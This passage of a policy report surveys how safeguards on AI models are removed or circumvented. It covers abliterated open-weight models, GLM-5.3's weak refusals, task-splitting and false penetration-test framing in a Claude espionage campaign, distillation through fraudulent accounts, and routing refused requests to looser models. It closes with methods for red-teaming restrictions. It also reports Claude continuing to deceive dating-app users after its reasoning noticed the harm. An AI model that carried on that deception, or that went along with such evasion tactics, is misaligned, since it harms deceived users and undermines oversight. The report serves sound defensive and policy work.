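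10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and a takedown would still work on those.

Most makers don't repackage models themselves. Of the accounts that published originals, 61% published only one, whereas three accounts produced 52% of all the repackaged copies. 10a Labs therefore considers repackaging the most concentrated stage of the supply, where acting against a few accounts would affect far more copies than pursuing individual makers. The effect might not last, because much of the repackaging is automated and new accounts could take it over.

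After 10a Labs collected its data, one of those three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted. 10a Labs says that these models persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many it could still find. Image models provide a clearer example. Under pressure from payment processors, another model-sharing site banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

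### What people build with modified models

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use or recommend a modified model, and found 1,643. General chatbots were the largest group at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software at 16% each.

GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so it includes more than crime. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs called the other 75% of applications ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, a tool that looks for weak passwords is useful both to a company checking its own network and to an attacker breaking into someone else's.

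Most of these projects seem to have attracted little attention. On GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again, the projects averaged seven stars each, or about 11,600 in total. But 110 of them mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge could use a modified model by sending it a message.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed and around the time a popular registry made models much easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation matters more to developers than the number of modified models available. This is plausible, although interest in building all kinds of AI applications was also growing.

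### What Hugging Face forbids

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports a similar figure for abliterated models, over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Both counts depend on how people label their models, so they aren't exact updates to the 10a Labs count.

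Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This rule depends on a model's purpose, so a model that has only lost its refusals may not break it. The platform can't easily judge purpose from the weights, because the same modified model can write a crime novel or a phishing email. The maker's description may be the best evidence available, but the maker can quickly rewrite it.

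In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. The copy's maker had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another modified copy on Hugging Face, under a more neutral name, to users who accepted certain conditions. The maker claimed that this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models that their makers openly promoted for offensive hacking also remained on the site, and Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

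### The case of GLM-5.3

Most modified models are far smaller than the best available. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

#### A two-week delay

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (*China's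 Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring and train away the refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under the permissive MIT licence. The delay before release could give defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers had the model, but it couldn't make the safeguards harder to remove.

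#### What the evaluators found

On 17 September, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

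In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined both GLM-5.3's ability and its safeguards. They report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, so outside evidence is useful.

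The security company Irregular tested the official, unmodified version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). An attacker would therefore not have needed a modified version to avoid refusals on tasks like these.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives more of Anthropic's results. The comparison was with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability.

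| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program's execution in open-source projects | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test. Both newer models still failed most of the time, but an attacker needs only one attempt to work.

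#### Modified copies within days

Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. In a separate set of Anthropic's tests, Stokel-Walker reports, the model complied with every harmful request after the safeguards were removed. Most users never needed to pay for the removal themselves, because a start-up launched a version without the refusals on 31 August, within days of the weights' release, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). The start-up promotes it for offensive security work and for testing other AI systems, apparently to attract developers frustrated by the caution of models like Fable 5.

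The start-up says its models still won't produce sexual content involving children or text about self-harm. It therefore now decides what the models refuse, in place of the provider, Z.ai, and has chosen very differently. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities with no regulation. 商傳媒 notes that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks don't cover open models.

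### Whether removal leads to harm

People who make removal tools don't accept that they are making weapons. One developer told Stokel-Walker that their tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about modified models.

Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked the company's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios and Fortune (2026) describe. This is a good argument for letting defenders use less restricted models. It is a weaker argument for removing models' refusals, since Hugging Face appears to have used the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, and providers could instead approve defenders individually.

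In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, saw little public evidence of serious attacks a month after GLM-5.3's release. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims can take more than a month to discover a break-in, and they often can't tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

Researchers have documented attacks by AI agents, but the reports are weak evidence about refusal removal. According to Fortune, the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in the real world. Axios reports that in August, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Both findings were published before GLM-5.3's weights, and an open-source agent doesn't necessarily run on a modified model.

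The evidence of harm is much stronger for modified image generators than for modified language models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sokhansanj's survey covers only language models, so it leaves out these generators.

#### What downloads can and cannot measure

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of modified models. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million at the time. One person may account for many downloads. Someone who rents a new cloud computer each day may download the same model each time, and a researcher may download dozens of models to compare them. Download figures were also missing for nearly 10% of the repositories.

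Other errors make the figures too low. A model downloaded once can run a chatbot that thousands of people use, and people can share copies without downloading them from Hugging Face again. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one modified model among 529 on a large model-hosting service, and concluded that cloud hosting was a minor gap in the data. That gap may be growing, as 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own modified model and now sells access to several, which customers can use without downloading anything.

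Even a perfect count of users would not show what they could have done without the modified model. Someone who uses one to write a fraudulent email might have got the same email from an ordinary model by lying about its purpose. To estimate the harm from removing refusals, a provider would have to compare what people achieve with the modified model and with the original, including its known bypasses. For GLM-5.3 and hacking, the difference may be small because the original refused so little. It should be larger for a capable model whose refusals are hard to get past by wording alone.

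## Case reports of deployers and users who got round restrictions

Case reports, unlike download counts, can show who got round a restriction and why. Those who did so include police forces, spies and rival AI companies. Most of the well-documented cases involve products that run on a provider's servers. In some, the provider had only recommended the limit, so the deployer didn't have to bypass anything.

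### Face matching without a threshold

Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, compares a photo with a database of faces and gives each possible match a confidence score. Customers can set a threshold to exclude weaker matches. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Rekognition to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the default threshold of 80% was wrong for policing and that it recommended 99%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

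The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was Rekognition's only known police customer when Gizmodo contacted it in 2019. A spokesperson said the office neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Officers got a ranked list of the likeliest matches, however low the scores. Such a list can include suspects even when the person in the photo isn't in the database. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in a year, and that police said the system had led to dozens of arrests.

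It would be unfair to call this evasion, because Amazon had worked with the department to develop this kind of system, according to *About-Face* by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Meanwhile, Amazon kept answering critics by citing the 99% recommendation. In June 2020 it announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition and later extended the halt.

Amazon could have made 99% the lowest setting available to police, much as Microsoft enforces a minimum group size of five in Viva Insights. That would have made the product less useful to the sheriff's office, which also ran searches on sketches of suspects, because few sketches would probably score that high.

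### Licence-plate searches

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, read their licence plates and store the results in a central database. Its customers, many of them police forces, decide whether to let others search the data from their cameras, and can share it with particular agencies, across their state or nationwide. Flock is the provider, each police force is a deployer, and the officers who run searches are end users.

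Washington State bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) used public records requests to check whether federal immigration agents could search data from the state's cameras anyway. It found that at least eight local agencies had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the data of at least ten police departments that hadn't explicitly authorised it.

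The researchers couldn't establish how the Border Patrol got access to those ten departments' data. The departments may have ticked a box that opens their data to nationwide searches, or Flock may have given the Border Patrol wider access. Flock had already admitted running a pilot programme with the Border Patrol's parent agency, after giving inaccurate information about its federal work.

Federal agents can also ask a local officer to run a search for them. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 camera networks and gave the reason as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Sharing settings can't prevent this, because they control who can run a search but not who receives the results. Lynnwood police shared only with agencies in Washington State and had no Border Patrol searches, but their log still contained immigration-related searches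 by other police. The researchers could identify such searches only when officers gave a revealing reason, so the true number is probably higher.

Even the deployers would have struggled to work out who could see what. Renton's police had a report listing 91 organisations that shared data with them, but their search log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

#### Flock's reply and what followed

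Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) said that customers had complete control over sharing and that the company never shared their data without their knowledge or permission. The company had also removed federal agencies from statewide and nationwide searches, and added filters to block searches about immigration or reproductive healthcare where state law forbids them.

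Three months later, a Californian city contradicted the claim about permission. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock turned on nationwide searching for one camera in 2024 without the police department's knowledge, and that several federal agencies used it. Flock kept no records from that period, so it can't tell whether those agencies obtained any plate data. Statewide searching also let agencies the police hadn't approved search data from 29 of the city's 30 cameras. According to the City of Berkeley (2026), more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches.

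In Mountain View, the provider undid a restriction that the deployer wanted to keep. The city credits its police department's own audit with the discovery, but the local newspaper, Mountain View Voice (2026), says the discovery followed its public records request. The police chief shut off the cameras in February 2026, and the city council ended the contract.

Flock's filters also let officers enter "investigation", or even "hehehe", as the reason for a search, according to the ACLU (2026). Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, but officers could select one whether or not it was true.

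In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (August 2026), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced that several optional controls would become compulsory for police by the end of the year. Officers will need a case code for every search except emergency searches, which an administrator will review. Software will look for abnormal activity, such as repeated searches for a single plate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and lock out the officer until an administrator has checked it.

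These controls should help against an officer who is stalking someone without the department's knowledge. They will probably do much less when the department itself wants the searches, because the administrator who reviews them works for the department.

### Splitting tasks in a spying campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

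The main restriction was Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. As in the experiments on decomposition, the attackers split the work into small tasks that seemed innocent without the full context. They also told the model that it worked for a cybersecurity company and was testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

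Anthropic found the campaign through monitoring on its own servers. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The attackers had already stolen data by the time Anthropic cut off their accounts. Anthropic then expanded its monitoring and built better filters.

#### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that criminals and lone activists were now using the methods of the 2025 campaign, partly because anyone could download software that automated much of the work.

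Some operators also combined providers. One ran a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

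An activist attacked European political organisations in a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The requests appeared to come from the keys' real owners and were mixed with their ordinary traffic. That makes it much harder for a provider to link the parts of a split task by looking at accounts.

The closest case to an ordinary deployer misusing a product involves a network of dating apps. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps were advertised as fully human. The studio's system prompt looked like one for ordinary role-play, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible within any single conversation. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm, but it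 continued anyway.

Some restrictions did hold. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher working on a dangerous virus to its weakest models, which gave much less help than its best ones could have. The company also found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, but Fable was available for only a little over two months of the period, and Mythos only to selected organisations.

### Rivals that train on a model's answers

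Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The restriction therefore depends partly on a contract and partly on Anthropic's checks on customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They bought access through resellers that replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Each request could look harmless, but Anthropic noticed tens of thousands of similar ones aimed at the same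 narrow skills.

Anthropic's September report accuses seven companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

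Anthropic had strengthened its detection and identity checks after the first accusations. The increase suggests these measures didn't deter the companies, although better detection may account for some of it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text, and it is now working on stronger protections.

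Attackers can also switch to a model that is easier to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It identified the companies mostly from internet addresses and account data, which outsiders can't easily check. Just Security reports that OpenAI, another competitor, told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions too.

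Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate training method, so it bases its case on the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms and regional limits. It also says that the Chinese companies' progress depended in significant part on American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the training helped.

### A military customer that negotiates the limits

A powerful customer may be able to negotiate a restriction away instead of getting round it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War failed to agree on terms for military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and didn't believe the contracts it had seen would do so.

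OpenAI then signed its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the deal protects both of Anthropic's limits and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also told the government it shouldn't designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

The contract allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department could change its own policy, but OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to the laws and policies in force at signing. The published wording clearly supports this for one directive, which it cites by date. The clause about human control has no date, so its protection is less certain.

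The original wording on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After further talks, OpenAI announced a stronger clause on 2 March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Because the clause says "intentional", it could still be disputed whether it covers data on Americans that the Department collects while watching someone else.

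OpenAI can end the contract if it learns that the Department has broken the terms. Because OpenAI might not learn of a breach, the agreement also includes limits that OpenAI controls. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the filters, and its security-cleared staff work with the Department. Because the Department never holds the weights, these controls are much harder for it to remove than a promise in a contract.

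OpenAI's controls still have to detect a violation. A request to summarise someone's movements could look the same whether the person is a foreign spy or an American whom the Department has no right to monitor. The filter may be unable to tell which, because that depends on facts outside the request. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. This is fairly convincing for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a remote system that chooses targets. OpenAI's announcement reports no test of any of these controls.

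### Which cases become known

These reports show that people use these routes in practice, but not how often. Flock points to recent arrests of officers as evidence that its audit software works. The ACLU replies that the software could be catching 95% of offenders or 5%, since nobody knows how many there are. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical.

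Reports also rarely include failed attempts. In one exception, Anthropic describes a company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, so the safeguard would have scored well on a test of average success rate. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

The known cases come disproportionately from places where somebody keeps records and has a reason to disclose them. The researchers in Washington could request police logs under public records law, although several agencies refused. An employee usually can't use that law to get data from a private employer's dashboard.

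Anthropic can study requests to Claude, but it can't see what happens after an operator sends a refused request to another company's model. Someone who runs a modified model on their own computer may leave no record with any provider. A provider that monitors its hosted models and publishes what it finds will therefore appear to have more misuse than one that releases model weights and can't see how people use them.

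## How to test a restriction against a hostile deployer

A provider that wants to publish a model's weights has to find out beforehand what a hostile deployer could do with them. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It assumed someone would remove the model's refusals, and trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

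Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

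OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero while preserving its general ability. It then trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. The main measurements began after the refusals had failed, because OpenAI's release decision depended on how much harm the model could help with when it no longer refused.

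OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had already rated below "High" capability. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. If the retrained model was no more capable than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too.

The biology copy scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On long questions about creating biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The copy did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the copy did about as well as o3 on average.

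Training on hacking exercises made little difference. The original model had never refused these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the hostile training. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the rival models that training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI's *Estimating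 worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their agents had only basic tools, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also combine gpt-oss with better agent software than existed in August 2025.

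Comparing a release with other open models can also hide a gradual increase in capability. If every provider accepts releases that score up to three points above the best existing open model, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points, although no single increase looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the increase.

#### What outsiders could check

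Three outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's method: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, because the model was weakest there.

METR (2025) describes the limits of its own review. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

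METR mainly criticizes OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

The review also left out actors with larger budgets than OpenAI had imagined. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest work and publishes the result. This gap is important because anyone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss could then build on the start-up's version.

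#### Later releases

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines took a similar approach with its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four independent organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use without increasing them, an effect that comparing test scores can miss.

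Testing doesn't always affect the release. The British and American testing bodies published their assessment of Kimi K3, including the failure of its safeguards, on 23 July 2026. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that Moonshot released the weights within days.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says developers use their own judgment to decide whether to release weights, with no shared standards. This is largely true of the decision, but governments have published much advice on testing, and the EU has some binding rules.

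### Official guidance

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what a safeguard must prevent and which attackers to consider, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they work, partly from outside testers, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough.

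These principles cover safeguards that control who gets access as well as those that stop harmful answers. They therefore apply to deployers, whose identity a provider can check before selling to them. UK AISI also published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to a decision about deployment.

The American counterpart is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). It is voluntary, and in late 2026 NIST's announcements listed a second public draft but no final version. The institute, now CAISI, recommends testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a finished product. It also suggests finding the least access a red team, a group that plays the attacker, needs to reach its goal. A hosted product may be safe enough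 if the team needs the weights, but keeping the weights private won't help if the team needs only an ordinary account.

The US institute also suggests ways to compensate when testers are weaker than the attackers they imitate. A company that can't spend as much time as a determined criminal can give its red team extra access or split a hard task into easier parts. Testers who substitute a harmless task for a dangerous one should choose a substitute that is at least as easy as the real task. Otherwise, they might fail at the substitute while a real attacker succeeds at the dangerous task.

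The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Its signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, for the way they release the model. They also agree, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators.

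#### Who must test a modified model in the EU

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider with duties of its own, but only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

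A modifier who passes the threshold must run adversarial tests only if the modified model counts as having systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier mainly has to document the change and the data used for it. Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A deployer who substantially modifies one takes over the provider's duties, which include checking that the system meets the Act's requirements.

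Removing a safeguard usually takes far less computing than the threshold. For the Deep Ignorance models, the threshold of a third of the original training compute would be roughly 600 times what the longest attack used, and abliteration involves no training.

An attacker with as much money as OpenAI imagined could reach the threshold of a third of the original training compute. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the larger gpt-oss model, so a third would be 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. For cheaper attacks, the only useful test is one the original provider runs before release, because the person who removes the safeguard probably has neither a duty nor a wish to test the result.

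### Stating a claim that a test could disprove

The official guidance is written mainly for powerful models, but much of it applies to ordinary products. Suppose a provider sells a hosted assistant that answers managers' questions about staff surveys. The assistant gives averages only for groups of five or more, refuses to profile individuals, and can read calendars but not send messages. The hostile deployer is a company director who wants to know how one employee, Ana, rated her manager on a scale from 1 to 5.

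"The assistant protects employees' privacy" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that a customer with full administrator rights, 20 accounts, one skilled engineer, $10,000 and a month can't work out an employee's rating any better than by guessing. The provider should write this down before the test starts. Otherwise, it can dismiss any successful attack afterwards as unrealistic.

Testers should start with any published bypass or modified model. They should also budget time for persistent attempts, because a company that wants to dismiss a troublesome employee can spend months trying to undo the restriction, while an end user may give up after an hour.

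Next, the provider lists everything the customer controls. The provider can sometimes tell from this list, without running a test, whether the customer can undo the restriction, for instance when the customer can export the raw survey answers.

### Testing every route

The five routes from settings to connected tools give the testers a starting list.

| Route | What the director controls | What the testers try |
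|---|---|---|
| Changing settings | Every option on the administrator's menu | The loosest permitted settings |
| Choosing small groups | Team lists, survey dates and dummy employees | Comparing results before and after Ana changes team |
| Changing the weights | The provider's fine-tuning service, if the contract includes it | Training on ordinary company files, then on files meant to weaken refusals |
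| Combining permitted answers | The wording, order and account of each question | Collecting parts of a profile through several accounts |
| Connecting tools | Other software on the company's network | Passing the assistant's answers to an agent that can also read staff messages |

A restriction can withstand each route separately and still fail when a deployer combines them. The five routes make 26 combinations of two or more, ten of them pairs. Testers probably can't test all 26 thoroughly, so they should begin with combinations in which one route removes an obstacle to another. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without hazardous knowledge may be safe until someone both fine-tunes it and gives it the missing documents.

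OpenAI came close to missing such a combination in one of its agents. Its engineers had dismissed two security flaws as "useless" because other safeguards seemed to prevent anyone from exploiting them. Researchers working with the US government then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking agents. According to CyberScoop, this combination could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate its user on other websites.

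Settings can also interact, and the number of configurations grows quickly. Twelve on-off switches have 4,096 combinations, but testers can use a standard software testing technique to cover every on-off combination of any two switches with seven configurations. This can miss a problem that requires three particular settings at once, so testers should also try the configurations that a hostile administrator would find most useful.

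Testers need to know when they have succeeded. For the staff assistant, they could create a fictional company with 100 employees, give each a random rating from 1 to 5 and try to recover the ratings. Guessing would get about 20 right on average, and would get 30 or more right only about 1% of the time.

The total score can look like luck even when testers can work out some employees' private ratings. Suppose they are certain of five employees' ratings and have to guess the other 95. They would expect about 24 correct answers, which ordinary luck could produce. Testers should therefore mark the answers they are sure of before they see the correct ones, because the chance of guessing all five marked answers correctly is only 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000.

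### Letting the testers search and adapt

A fixed list of old attacks mostly shows whether the provider has patched known problems. A hostile deployer sees what fails and tries something else. Testers should be able to adapt in the same way, with the whole budget available to them and at least as much information about the product as a real customer would have.

Automated search, as in TamperBench, can cover variations that would be tedious to try by hand. Testers should also run each attack several times, because Qi and colleagues' repeat runs showed that a single run can be very misleading.

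Testers should develop their attacks on one set of requests and measure them on another. Otherwise, they might find a wording that happens to work on a single question and overstate the danger. A method that also works on new requests is a much more serious finding.

Providers should test separately whether deployers could weaken a restriction by accident. For the staff assistant, this could mean fine-tuning the model on typical company documents, switching on the most popular options and checking whether it still refuses to profile people. This test takes little effort, and a provider could run it automatically for every new version.

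### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1% per attempt. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

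A 1% limit on the success rate is weaker than it sounds, because a deployer can automate thousands of attempts. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that a 300-attempt test finds nothing | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.3% |
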